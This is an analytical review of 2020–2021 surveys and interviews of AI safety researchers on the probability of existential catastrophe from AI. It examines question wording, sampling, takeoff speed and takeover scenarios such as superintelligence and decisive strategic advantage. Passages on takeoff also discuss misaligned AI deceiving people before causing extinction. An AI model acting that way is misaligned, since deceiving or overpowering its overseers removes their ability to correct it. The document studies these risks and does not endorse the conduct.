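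Even a careful reader can easily miss one of the conditions. Alexander's summary of the scenario in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, for example, ends with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs. A respondent who also allowed for a few AIs would give "Superintelligence" a higher figure than one who kept to the survey's wording and had to count that version elsewhere. The respondents who described variations on "Superintelligence" under "other scenarios" presumably kept to the wording. The 69% who had lowered their estimate of the scenario may also have been thinking of different versions of it.

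The two scenarios from Christiano's essay had a similar problem, since the survey compressed several pages into a sentence for each. In part 1, people permanently lose "some influence" over the future. Two respondents who expect people to lose the same amount of control could give this scenario very different probabilities. One might think that losing some influence is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, and give it a probability near zero. The other might reason that the question already assumes an existential catastrophe, so the loss must be drastic, and give it 20%.

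### Clarke's retrospective and a specialist's reply

In October 2021, four months after the results came out, Clarke wrote a retrospective for people planning similar surveys. He regretted relying so heavily on specific questions. The team had expected numerical answers to be easier to analyse than written ones, but he wrote that specific questions work only if their concepts are precise. He considered "existential catastrophe" vague and a loss of at least 10% of the value of the future precise. Respondents may interpret a vague concept differently, and the failure can be "silent" because the organisers combine the answers without ever finding out that people answered different questions.

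Clarke did not think that sharper definitions would have solved the problem, because nearly all researchers would have had to accept the same way of dividing up the possibilities, and for many of these ideas no such division existed. Another part of the survey had failed for this reason. The team had planned to report which arguments motivated people to work on AI safety and governance, and had sorted the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* explains that a specific argument includes more detail than a general one about how AI will develop and exactly how it threatens humanity's long-term potential. Some respondents rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the team could not draw any clear conclusions from their answers.

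Clarke recommended combining specific questions with more open ones, such as asking people to assume that an AI catastrophe has occurred and say what they would expect its main causes to be. The survey had only two open questions, and their answers interested readers most. He also thought the team should have considered interviews. An interviewer can check that both people understand a question the same way, ask about the reasoning behind an answer, and improve a bad question after a few conversations, whereas a bad question in a survey spoils all the answers to it. Interviews take longer per person, but the field had so few researchers that interviewing them might have taken less time overall than the team spent perfecting its questionnaire.

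A survey specialist from the research organisation Rethink Priorities agreed with much of this, but warned against turning too eagerly to open questions. People who write freely use their own concepts, so they may in effect be answering different questions, which makes their answers harder to compare or combine. Interpreting the answers also involves subjective choices. Researchers can limit these by deciding in advance how to classify answers, but this again forces people's ideas into categories that may not suit them. Open questions also take more effort to answer. Some respondents get tired or annoyed and skip questions or give up, and those who remain may differ from those who leave. Telling people that the questions are optional does not entirely prevent this.

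With open questions, the researchers would have had to classify the scenarios instead of the respondents, and I think that would have been an improvement in this case. If Ana and Ben had each described their arms-race story in writing, a researcher could have seen that they agreed and put both answers in the same category, and others could have checked that decision. Nobody can tell whether they agreed from a number alone. But the specialist is right that 75 written answers would not have produced comparable probabilities without some shared set of categories. The specialist suggested doing an open-ended study first and using it to help shape a separate survey with fixed questions, which looks like the best fit for a field that had not yet agreed on its categories.

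Clarke's other main regret was that the team had not preregistered the study. He had mostly relied on staring at the data until he found something interesting. The team wrote up its conclusions, learned from feedback that they were flawed, and had to start again, and he felt a bit lucky that the results contained some fairly clear patterns. The team couldn't get outside help with the analysis because it had promised not to share individual answers. The specialist noted that researchers often don't preregister exploratory work, which aims to describe what is there, and most of the survey was exploratory. The claim of "considerable disagreement" is slightly different, because it requires a judgement about how much spread is considerable, and the team had not set a threshold beforehand.

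### The findings that survive

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett believed that their main findings held up despite the flaws, although they would have done many things differently and advised readers to be cautious. They were right that respondents disagreed. At least one respondent gave each of the five scenarios 70% or more, while at least half of the answers for each were 12.5% or lower. If respondents had identical beliefs and differed only in how they sorted stories into scenarios, a gap that wide would require well over half of the probability to belong to ambiguous stories. That is hard to believe, and Riche's objection, if correct, makes it even less likely. However, it is unclear how much of the disagreement was real. Misreadings could also have hidden some disagreement, since two people with different expectations may give the same number if they interpret an option differently.

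The finding that respondents had low confidence also holds, but it has more than one possible explanation. Someone with firm views about AI would still have had reason to choose a low certainty rating if they did not know whether to count a preventable nuclear war.

The results are a very unreliable ranking of the five scenarios, because the averages were so close that a few respondents like Ana and Ben could have changed the order. They better support the conclusion that no single scenario dominated expectations, since a scenario that most respondents considered far more likely than the rest should have stood out even with untidy categories.

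The median of 50% for the three scenarios about misaligned AI is more reliable than the figures for each of them. A respondent who is unsure whether a story belongs under "Superintelligence" or part 2 gets the same total either way, as long as they count it once. But some stories also fit war or misuse, so the total still depends on whether Riche was right that such stories are rare.

The 20% median for "other scenarios" is the hardest figure to interpret, since that category could include new ideas, variations on old ones, mixtures of several scenarios and disasters that AI failed to prevent. The written answers are more useful than the number because they contain ideas that the five descriptions left out, such as a slow decay of institutions. Martin had to revise the survey's categories to include them.

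## How likely did researchers think a catastrophe was, and why did two surveys differ?

The scenario survey's conditional probabilities assume an AI catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely respondents thought one was. Respondents estimated that in a separate question, and their median answer was 10%. Nine months later, Rob Bensinger asked a partly overlapping group of researchers two questions that left out some of the dangers the scenario survey counted. His medians should therefore have been lower, but they were 20% and 30%. The quantifiable explanations account for only part of the gap.

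### The Bensinger survey

The survey grew out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave a fairly low probability to a catastrophe in which AI systems seize power. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the comments that published figures of this kind led readers to underestimate the risk. One of his examples was a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, which put the chance of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%.

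He also repeated his September 2017 forecast that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would see a more than 10% chance of unsolved technical safety problems permanently and drastically reducing the future's value. A commenter in the same discussion offered to bet that this was false in 2021 and doubted that it had been true in 2017, so Bensinger decided to find out.

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a survey that ran from 3 to 26 May 2021. It went to about 117 people, and 44 answered, a response rate of about 38%. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. The figure of 117 is approximate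 because one contact counted from memory, and another posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many members fitted the description.

Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

- The research question asked about a loss that results from humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research.
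- The misalignment question asked about a loss that results from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Clarifying notes explained "enough" research by asking respondents to compare the actual future with that of an otherwise similar world that had made an enormous effort on technical safety. Bensinger's example was ten thousand top researchers, copied into computers as simulated brains, who work together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds human-level AI. He did not want respondents to use a future in which God hands humanity a perfect program as the comparison.

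A respondent could reasonably give different answers to the two questions. Someone might think misaligned AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an enormous research effort would prevent it in two thirds of cases. That person would answer 20% to the research question and 30% to the misalignment question, matching the survey's medians.

The table shows the results by stated affiliation. Bensinger supplied nearly all of the figures, some of them in later discussion. The 33% is calculated from the others.

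| Stated affiliation | Respondents | Research question, mean | Research question, median | Misalignment question, mean | Misalignment question, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | about 33% | | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Individual answers covered almost the whole scale. One respondent gave 1.9% and 2%, but added that they still considered it about 94% likely that humans would build human-level AI. Another gave 98% and 96%. A third gave ranges of 10% to 50% for the research question and 10% to 90% for the misalignment question.

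### Different readings of the two questions

Many respondents wrote that their probabilities were unstable or might change if they thought for longer. Others explained how they had interpreted the questions, and some of their interpretations differed widely.

One respondent answered 10% to the research question and 50% to the misalignment question. The 50% included futures in which humanity never develops sufficiently advanced AI, because the AI systems that did exist in those futures would fail to give people what they wanted. This respondent found such cases "somewhat vacuous" and would have answered about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question.

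Another respondent answered 15% and 30%, but was unsure what counted as research. The respondent assumed that ten thousand researchers would study safety for 200 years and then hand a blueprint to whoever is building the AI, who might not follow it. The prospects would be much better if the researchers built the AI themselves. Under that reading, the respondent's answer to the research question would also have been about 30%, because the effort would have prevented nearly all of the catastrophes.

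A respondent who answered 10% and 5% read the research question broadly in another way. This person reasoned that a massive research effort might also solve coordination problems, including nuclear war and climate change. Any catastrophe caused by a coordination failure could therefore count as the result of too little AI safety research, even if no AI system had misbehaved.

The word "drastically" was also ambiguous. A reader of the results asked whether a future 99.9% as good as the best possible one would qualify. Bensinger said it would not, but a permanent loss of 10% would. Other readers pointed out that Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he thought it hardly mattered, since many AI catastrophes would destroy 98% or more of the future's value. He later agreed that a number would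 have been better. The vagueness probably had little effect on respondents thinking of human extinction, and more on those thinking of a pleasant but disappointing future.

In a summary posted in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, called the disagreement about scenarios "yet another reason" not to take Bensinger's figures too seriously. Researchers also disagreed about how large the risk was.

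### The 2017 forecast

To check his forecast, Bensinger looked at the technical safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations in it: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind. Of these 19 researchers, 11 (58%) had answered the research question with more than 10%. That share was well short of 80%. Bensinger thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but he also took it as a reason to doubt the original claim.

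With only 19 people, the true share of researchers who gave more than 10% could be quite different. If the 19 were a random sample from a large group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to about 80%. The interval excludes any share that would produce a result at least this extreme, in one direction, less than 2.5% of the time. If the true share were 80%, a sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such answers about 2.3% of the time, so 80% falls just outside the interval. At a true share of 34%, it would contain 11 or more about as rarely. The result counts only narrowly against the forecast.

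The forecast was about AI safety researchers, and Bensinger had originally planned to survey only the technical ones. Of the 15 technical researchers in the group, 10 (67%) gave a probability above 10%. The interval for that result runs from about 38% to 88%, which includes 80%. Only one of the other four people gave a probability above 10%. Strategy researchers may have been less worried, but four people are too few to tell.

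The exact threshold also mattered, because 10% is a popular round number and an answer of exactly 10% counted against a forecast of "more than 10%". Bensinger's notes on duplicate answers show that at least two of the technical researchers answered exactly 10%. If the forecast had said "at least 10%", at least 12 of the 15 technical researchers (80%) would have met it.

The forecast looks less accurate when MIRI's respondents are excluded. Among the 22 respondents who named some other organisation, the median answer to the research question was 10%, so at most half of them gave a higher figure. Some of these 22 worked at Open Philanthropy, which was not in the forecast, and some were not researchers in the relevant sense. Still, a claim about what at least 80% of the field believed should hold even without the field's most pessimistic organisation. No respondent named DeepMind, so the survey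 can't test that part of the forecast.

### Total risk in the scenario survey

The scenario survey asked three versions of a question about the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The abridged results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* left out the answers. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gave the medians. Sam Clarke gave both medians and means in the discussion of Bensinger's results, a few days before his team's write-up appeared.

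| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, without further work by people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 25% | 32% |

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. In the third version, respondents imagined that people who share the ideas of longtermism or the two related movements put no more money or work into AI safety and governance, while everything else stayed the same.

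Individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. As with the scenario figures, a few very high answers pull the means above the medians. On average, respondents placed about half of the risk within 50 years (by 2070). They placed the rest later, which matters when comparing these figures with estimates that stop at a particular date.

The answers to the third version suggest that respondents expected the community's future work to reduce the risk substantially. The mean falls from 32% without that work to 23% with it, so respondents on average credited it with removing 9 percentage points of risk. The median falls further, from 25% to 10%, although the difference between two medians is not necessarily the reduction that a typical respondent expected. Many respondents were part of that community, so they knew its work well but also had a reason to think highly of it.

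### The size of the gap

The mean answer to Bensinger's misalignment question was 40%, 17 points above the scenario survey's 23%, and the medians differed by 20 points. But the scenario survey also counted catastrophes from war and misuse, which can happen even when AI systems do exactly what their users want. A respondent who answered both surveys consistently should therefore have given Bensinger the same number or a lower one.

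On average, respondents to the scenario survey gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI 49% of the probability. Multiplying the mean total risk of 23% by that share gives a rough estimate of 11% for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Counting all "other scenarios" as misaligned AI would raise the share to 74% and the estimate to about 17%. Both estimates are far below Bensinger's comparable figure of 40%.

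The multiplication is exact only if the respondents who saw the most risk did not also attribute a larger share of it to misalignment. They may well have, in which case 11% is too low. But the true figure cannot be higher than 23%, which was the respondents' estimate for all AI catastrophes together.

The research question leads to the same conclusion. If more safety research would have prevented a catastrophe, then humanity could have avoided it by handling AI differently, so it also falls within the scenario survey's definition. Yet the mean estimate for this part of the risk in Bensinger's survey was 30%, higher than the scenario survey's mean for the whole risk.

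Clarke listed random noise among the possible causes. Chance could account for some of the gap but probably not for most of it. If the answers in each survey had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a generous allowance, the standard error of the difference between the two means would be

30 × √(1/44 + 1/75) ≈ 5.7 points.

The 17-point gap is three times the standard error. Even if every answer in both surveys were either 0% or 100%, the most extreme case, the standard error would be about 9 points and the gap nearly twice that. These calculations treat the respondents as random samples, which they were not. They therefore rule out chance, but not a difference between the kinds of people who answered each survey.

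### MIRI staff and other differences between the groups

MIRI is the obvious place to look for such a difference. Five of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, or 19%. In the scenario survey, the figure was one in 43, or about 2%. The five MIRI answers to the misalignment question had a mean of 80%, and without them the mean for everyone else would be

(44 × 40% − 5 × 80%) / 39 ≈ 35%.

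The subgroup means in the table above give the same result, so MIRI's five known respondents account for about 5 of the 17 points. They affect the median even less, because removing their answers would move it down only two or three places in the ranking of 44, even if theirs were the five highest.

More MIRI staff may have answered without giving an affiliation. The 17 people who gave none had a mean answer of 45% on the misalignment question, compared with 28% for those who named an organisation other than MIRI. A mean of 45% is what we would expect if five or six of the 17 worked at MIRI and averaged 80%, while the rest averaged 28%. That is possible, since Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI and only five are accounted for. The group may also have included people who had recently left OpenAI.

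If this is what happened, and the 22 respondents who stated another affiliation represent everyone outside MIRI, the mean falls to 28%, not far above the scenario survey's 23%. But the 28% covers only misalignment, and the rough adjustment above puts the matching figure from the scenario survey at 11% to 17%. The median among these 22 respondents was 26%, compared with 10% in the scenario survey. MIRI could therefore explain much of the difference in means but leave most of the difference in medians unexplained.

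Before Bensinger released the results, Michael Aird, a researcher who collected estimates of existential risk, guessed that MIRI staff would make up a quarter of the respondents and give a mean of 40% on the research question, and that everyone else would give a mean of 7%. Judging by the respondents who stated an affiliation, he probably overestimated MIRI's share, but his overall forecast of about 14% was still less than half the actual mean. Both groups were much more pessimistic than he had guessed, with a mean of 19% among the respondents outside MIRI.

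The two surveys also went to partly different organisations. Both included MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. Only Bensinger approached OpenAI and DeepMind, while the scenario survey went to eight other organisations and to independent researchers. Bensinger thought his list had more AI researchers and fewer groups that were small or not mainly concerned with advanced AI. He also guessed that his survey reached more people who worked on alignment but had not thought much about forecasting, and that the scenario survey reached more people who had carefully estimated the risk but mainly worked on something else, such as preventing pandemics.

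This could explain much of the difference, since people tend to work on what worries them. But including OpenAI does not seem to have raised Bensinger's figures. Respondents who said they worked there gave a mean of about 21% on the misalignment question, below the average for respondents outside MIRI. A proper test would compare answers from the four organisations that took part in both surveys, but nobody has published one.

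### Wording and answer options

Clarke suggested that the wording may have lowered estimates in the scenario survey and raised them in Bensinger's. The scenario survey used the term "existential catastrophe", and some respondents may have skipped the definition and thought only of extinction. Bensinger's phrase about the future's value was intended to mean much the same thing, but to Clarke it sounded like something more likely to happen.

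Comments from some of Bensinger's respondents support this. One answered 20% to both questions after splitting the difference between a future in which "we destroy the world" and a wonderful future that could have been far better, and would have given a lower figure with only the first in mind. Three others said how a different reading would change their answer to the misalignment question, and all three would have lowered it, from 50% to 15%, from 56% to 38%, and from 96% to 85%. If other respondents read the question as broadly without mentioning it, the wording could account for a large part of the gap. But Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left more substantive comments, so it is mostly unknown how those with low estimates read the question.

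The surveys also collected probabilities differently. Bensinger let people write in any probability. The scenario survey gave them a list of 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many small values would suggest that small answers were normal. The list also began with the lowest values, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

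The list of options may have influenced the answers, but a drift towards the middle of the list can't easily explain a median of 10%. The middle option was 20%, and choosing at random would have given an average of 33%. Answers of 10% were also common in Bensinger's survey, which had no list. To measure the list's effect, researchers would have to give half of a group the list and the other half an empty box.

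Bensinger also mentioned that his survey took a few minutes while the other took much longer, so his may have attracted more people who were busy or not very interested in the subject. It is hard to guess whether such people would be more or less worried than the rest.

### Pressure on respondents

Respondents to the Bensinger survey knew who was running it. Bensinger acknowledged that he worked at MIRI, that his own high estimate of the risk was public, and that people who had followed the forum discussion might have had his figures in mind. Some respondents may have moved their answers towards his. People who shared his worries may also have been more willing to reply, although there is little sign of this among MIRI staff, who made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents with a known affiliation.

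Bensinger thought researchers were under more pressure to understate the risk than to overstate it. In his view, they sound like sober scientists if they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets if they call it likely. They might also keep high estimates to themselves for fear of causing a panic or encouraging governments and companies to race. He thought similar worries had led scientists to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020.

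One participant in the scenario survey described feeling some of this pressure. They felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, because it might make them or their community look strange, but they gave their real figures anyway. At other times, after talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting, they noticed that they had given lower estimates than usual.

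Aird objected that if people hide their pessimism in public, confidential surveys should produce higher figures than signed estimates. Bensinger's did, but three earlier anonymised surveys did not: one from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, one of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, and the scenario survey itself. The scenario survey is the most relevant of the three, because the 2008 survey is old and the experts in the Grace survey came from a different field. A desire to look respectable might explain why published estimates are low, but it does not explain why the scenario survey's figures were so much lower than Bensinger's, since both surveys were confidential.

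The person who had felt uneasy suggested that experts who understate the risk in public could indirectly lower the estimates other people give in private. Respondents with less expertise may defer to what they think is the expert consensus, which they learn about from public estimates. This would have affected the scenario survey more if, as this person suspected, it had gone to a broader group.

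### Aird's database of published estimates

Aird started his collection in 2020 because a few estimates were having too much influence. He explained in *Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) that people in the field kept citing the 2008 conference survey, which reportedly had only 13 participants. He expected the same to happen with the estimates in Toby Ord's new book. He hoped that putting more estimates in one place would make people rely less on any one of them. He warned that many were quick guesses, that it was often hard to tell exactly what they measured, and that people who study existential risk are probably more pessimistic than average to begin with.

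AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* (2023), which draws heavily on the database, includes the figures below. They show how much the definitions vary.

| Source | Year | Subject of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Fodor | 2020 | Unaligned AI takes permanent control over humanity | 0.05% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from advanced AI by 2070 | 5% |
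| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Existential risk caused by AI | 5% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | 10% |
| Paul Christiano | 2019 | Expected share of the future's value lost through failure to align AI | 10% |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2020 | AI threatens humanity's survival or permanently limits its potential | 5–30% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential risk caused by AI | 50% |
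| Nate Soares | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from advanced AI by 2070 | 77% |

Aird compared Bensinger's results with about 15 earlier estimates and found that they would rank roughly fourth highest. This puzzled him because an average of 44 people should fall near the middle of a collection of individual opinions, especially when most of those individuals worked at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed. He considered chance, differences in definition, an unusually pessimistic set of respondents, and the possibility that optimists were more likely to publish their numbers. None of these seemed to him big enough to explain the ranking, and he remained confused.

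Different time limits explain part of the gap between Bensinger's results and the published estimates. Several of the published estimates cover only the next 50 or 100 years, while Bensinger set no time limit. Respondents to the scenario survey put about half of the total risk beyond 50 years. If other researchers thought the same, Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 would correspond to about 10% with no time limit. But even after doubling, estimates of 5% or 10% would still be below Bensinger's 30% or 40%.

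The scenario survey's median of 10% is close to the middle of the published estimates, which gives some support to that survey over Bensinger's. But the survey and the published estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement may come partly from researchers repeating the same number. Ord's 10% had appeared earlier in 2020, and respondents who had little confidence in their own judgement could have used it as a starting point that August. Aird had warned of this in April, when he wrote that people might anchor on the few estimates they knew and pass them on to one another.

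## What did researchers say when asked about takeoff directly?

The published results of the scenario survey and the Bensinger survey contain estimates of risk but not of takeoff speed. More direct evidence comes from five interviews that AI Impacts held in August and September 2019, and from a forum poll in November 2020. Four of the five interviewees thought a sudden jump in capability was unlikely, but AI Impacts had approached them because they were relatively optimistic about AI. The poll included a question based on Christiano's output-doubling test. The question's first wording contained a mistake, and the written discussion doesn't record how any named researcher answered it.

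### The AI Impacts interviews

Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported that all five interviewees "seemed to believe in non-discontinuous takeoff". They were Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and two PhD students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Bergal also noticed that several were optimistic because they expected people to fix problems with AI as they came up, which is easier if AI improves in small steps.

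Shah relied on this argument most. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he reasoned that if AI develops gradually, systems will fail in minor ways before any can fail in a way that kills everyone. He thought an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if no weaker system had been caught trying to deceive people first. He also expected researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of hiding it. As a precedent, he cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed once someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly.

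Shah used "gradual progress" to mean an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then one four times as capable. He would worry if the best system stayed at twice human ability for a few months and then someone suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable as a human.

Shah also gave numbers. He put the chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humanity at about 90%, even if longtermists did nothing more about it. But if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he thought the chance of doom was about 70%, or perhaps more. Together, these figures limit how likely he can have thought such a jump. The jump alone contributes 70% of its own probability to the total risk, and the total is only 10%, so the probability of a jump can be at most

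10% / 70% ≈ 14%.

The chance of a jump would be that high only if AI posed no danger without one. Shah wavered between 80% and 90% for the chance that things go well, and at 80% the limit rises to about 29%. He also trusted the 70% less than most of his other figures, because he found it hard to picture the jump happening. The limit applies only to a jump as extreme as the one he described, so he may have thought smaller jumps more likely.

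Hanson, who had first debated takeoff with Yudkowsky more than a decade earlier, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people overestimated the probability of the "Foom" scenario, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly and in one place. He framed the question as how "lumpy" progress is. If human-level AI is 200 years away on average but could arrive in one lump at any time, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which he agreed would justify starting safety work now. If it instead comes from many small advances, most of the 200 years will have to pass first, and people will see it coming.

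As evidence, Hanson pointed out that even the most cited papers in a field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved quite smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. This evidence is indirect at best, because citations measure how much researchers use an idea, which may have little to do with how much it improves a machine.

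Shah agreed with most of Hanson's argument but expected progress to look lumpy by one common measure, the number of tasks that AI does better than people. He summarised four of the interviews, including his own, in the Alignment Newsletter. There he suggested that people owe their range of skills to a few basic abilities, such as learning from culture, and that nearly every task requires these abilities at close to human level. When AI reaches that level, it may therefore overtake people at many tasks at about the same time, even if the basic abilities have improved steadily.

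### Fast growth without a jump

Gleave made a similar distinction between a jump and rapid growth. According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he thought discontinuous progress extremely unlikely. AI seemed to him to advance through an accumulation of tricks and computing power, and he didn't expect a single insight to complete it. He also thought a sudden, large increase in computing power was unlikely, because well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it. He allowed for exceptions, such as a burst of progress if funding returned after stopping for some years while computers kept improving.

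But Gleave also considered a fast takeoff plausible, in the sense of very rapid exponential growth, although he leaned slightly towards a slow one. He defined fast takeoff as output doubling in a six-month period before it doubles in a 24-month period. He was citing Christiano's test from memory and warned that he was probably mangling it. Christiano's periods are one year and four years.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose output grows by 3% a year and then doubles at a steady rate over 12 months. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because no four-year doubling came first. It is slow by Gleave's version, because output has doubled within 24 months but not yet within six. Starting from ordinary growth, a takeoff therefore has to be more abrupt to count as fast in Gleave's version, and he still found such a takeoff plausible. Bergal's phrase "non-discontinuous takeoff"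 fits his view, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he had ruled out a very rapid transformation.

### How much the agreement shows

Bergal has less evidence than her "all" suggests. She quotes Shah, Gleave and Hanson and links to Christiano's 2018 essay, but cites nothing from Davis. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* never mentions takeoff speed. Davis did reject the idea that a smart enough machine can do whatever it wants, arguing that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019. He would also have been surprised if AI had reached human level across the board within 50 years. Someone could hold both opinions and still expect machine intelligence to leap ahead once it arrived.

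Christiano clearly thought discontinuities were relatively unlikely, since Shah also wrote that the four researchers he summarised held this view, but it is less clear how much Christiano's optimism depended on it. The newsletter and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* both put more emphasis on "saving throws", his term for the ways disaster might not happen. For example, alignment may turn out not to be a problem, a little effort may be enough to solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems.

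Gleave also had several reasons for optimism. He gave 40% of the weight to his doubts about the traditional arguments for AI risk, and another 40% to his expectations that AI researchers would solve the safety problem in the normal course of their work and that they would take more interest in it as it got closer. Gradual progress makes both expectations more reasonable, but he did not list it as a separate reason.

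That leaves four researchers who agreed about discontinuity, two of them students at the same centre. Their agreement is weak evidence of the field's views because of how AI Impacts chose them. Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, writes that the project aimed to document the arguments of people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. If gradual takeoff is one of the main reasons for optimism, a search for optimists will mostly find people who expect gradual takeoff.

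A hypothetical field of 200 researchers shows how strong this effect can be. Half expect gradual progress and half expect a jump. Of the 100 gradualists, 40 are optimistic about AI, compared with 5 of the other 100. Four people picked at random from the whole field would all be gradualists about 6% of the time, but four picked at random from the 45 optimists would all be gradualists about 61% of the time. The agreement AI Impacts found would therefore be unsurprising even if the field were evenly divided.

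Bergal did not claim that it was typical. She had the impression that MIRI researchers generally expected human-level AI to arrive quickly, perhaps discontinuously, and thought that people would patch faulty systems and put them back into use. She called this a pretty big crux, meaning a point on which the wider disagreement depends. Shah said he had no clear picture of MIRI's reasons for believing in fast takeoff, but expected that learning them would make him think it more likely. If he expected that, he arguably should have already considered it somewhat more likely.

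Bergal was also struck by how little of the optimists' reasoning depended on technical knowledge of AI safety. She thought economists or sociologists might be better able to judge whether developers will fix a dangerous system properly, or whether technologies advance in small steps. So a safety researcher's opinion about takeoff may deserve less deference than their opinion about a technical problem.

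### The forum poll of November 2020

Takeoff was the direct subject of several questions in a poll that a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers published in November 2020. The poll was about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the organisers defined as a single system that can at least match any human at almost every economically relevant mental task. Four groups of questions bear on takeoff and its dangers:

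- Will AGI cause an existential catastrophe if everyone working on alignment carries on? And will it do so if the existing alignment community stops all its safety work immediately?
- Will a single AGI, or a single project, gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other respects to dominate the world completely?
- Will world "GDP growth" double over a four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval?
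- Will AGI cause an existential catastrophe if the four-year doubling comes first? And will it do so if the one-year doubling comes without it?

These questions were in some ways better than the interviews. They separated the speed of takeoff from the number of winners, which the "Superintelligence" scenario combines. In his interview, Shah had said how much more dangerous he thought a sudden jump in AI would be. In the last pair of questions, every participant was asked for a similar comparison.

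Anyone with an account could answer, so the respondents were not a sample of researchers. Users entered a probability by clicking on a chart that showed the names and answers of earlier respondents. One participant mentioned trying not to be swayed too much by other people's predictions. Because names were shown, researchers who were reluctant to state extreme views in public would have had reason to be cautious here too.

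The discussion below the poll quotes only a few of the answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had commented on a draft of the questions, is the only identifiable researcher whose figures appear there. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 53% if the alignment community continued its work and 93% if it stopped. A critic calculated that these figures implied about a 43% chance that the community would avert a catastrophe that would otherwise occur, since (93 − 53) / 93 ≈ 43%, but only a 7% chance that things would turn out well without it. The critic thought this left too little room for other possibilities, such as AI builders solving the problem themselves.

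Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly and might have made a mistake. After more thought, he kept the 7% but wondered whether he had been too optimistic about the world in which the community continues. His figures are far above the scenario survey's medians of 10% and 25% for similar questions, but they are one person's estimates.

The other figures come from users whose occupations the discussion doesn't make clear. One had given 85% on the first catastrophe question, the highest answer at the time, and asked why everyone else was so optimistic. The next two highest answers were 80% and 76%. Another user gave 40%, assuming the community continued its work. A third had recently lowered their estimate from about two thirds to one half because the big AI projects had safety teams that seemed to be doing good work. However, this user's recorded answer was 58%, entered in a pessimistic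 mood.

None of these figures are about takeoff. The discussion doesn't include any named researcher's answer to the questions about output doubling or decisive strategic advantage, so it doesn't show which kind of takeoff safety researchers expected.

### The third outcome

The discussion reveals a weakness in the questions. One participant pointed out that four of the answers have to be consistent, because the probability of a slow takeoff and the probabilities of catastrophe after a slow and a fast takeoff determine the overall probability of catastrophe. This participant's own answers were slightly inconsistent. They intuitively put the probability of catastrophe after a fast takeoff at 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%.

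Another participant objected that this works only if AI causes economic growth. This person thought AI might well kill everyone before output could rise that fast, in which case neither doubling would happen. The table shows how an invented respondent with similar views might divide up the possible futures.

| Future | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that future | Contribution to total risk |
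|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling comes first | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| One-year doubling comes first | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Neither doubling happens | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Total | 100% | | 47% |

This respondent's total risk is 47%. Someone who assumed that every takeoff is either slow or fast would apply the 50% figure to everything outside the first row and get (50% × 20%) + (50% × 50%) = 35%.

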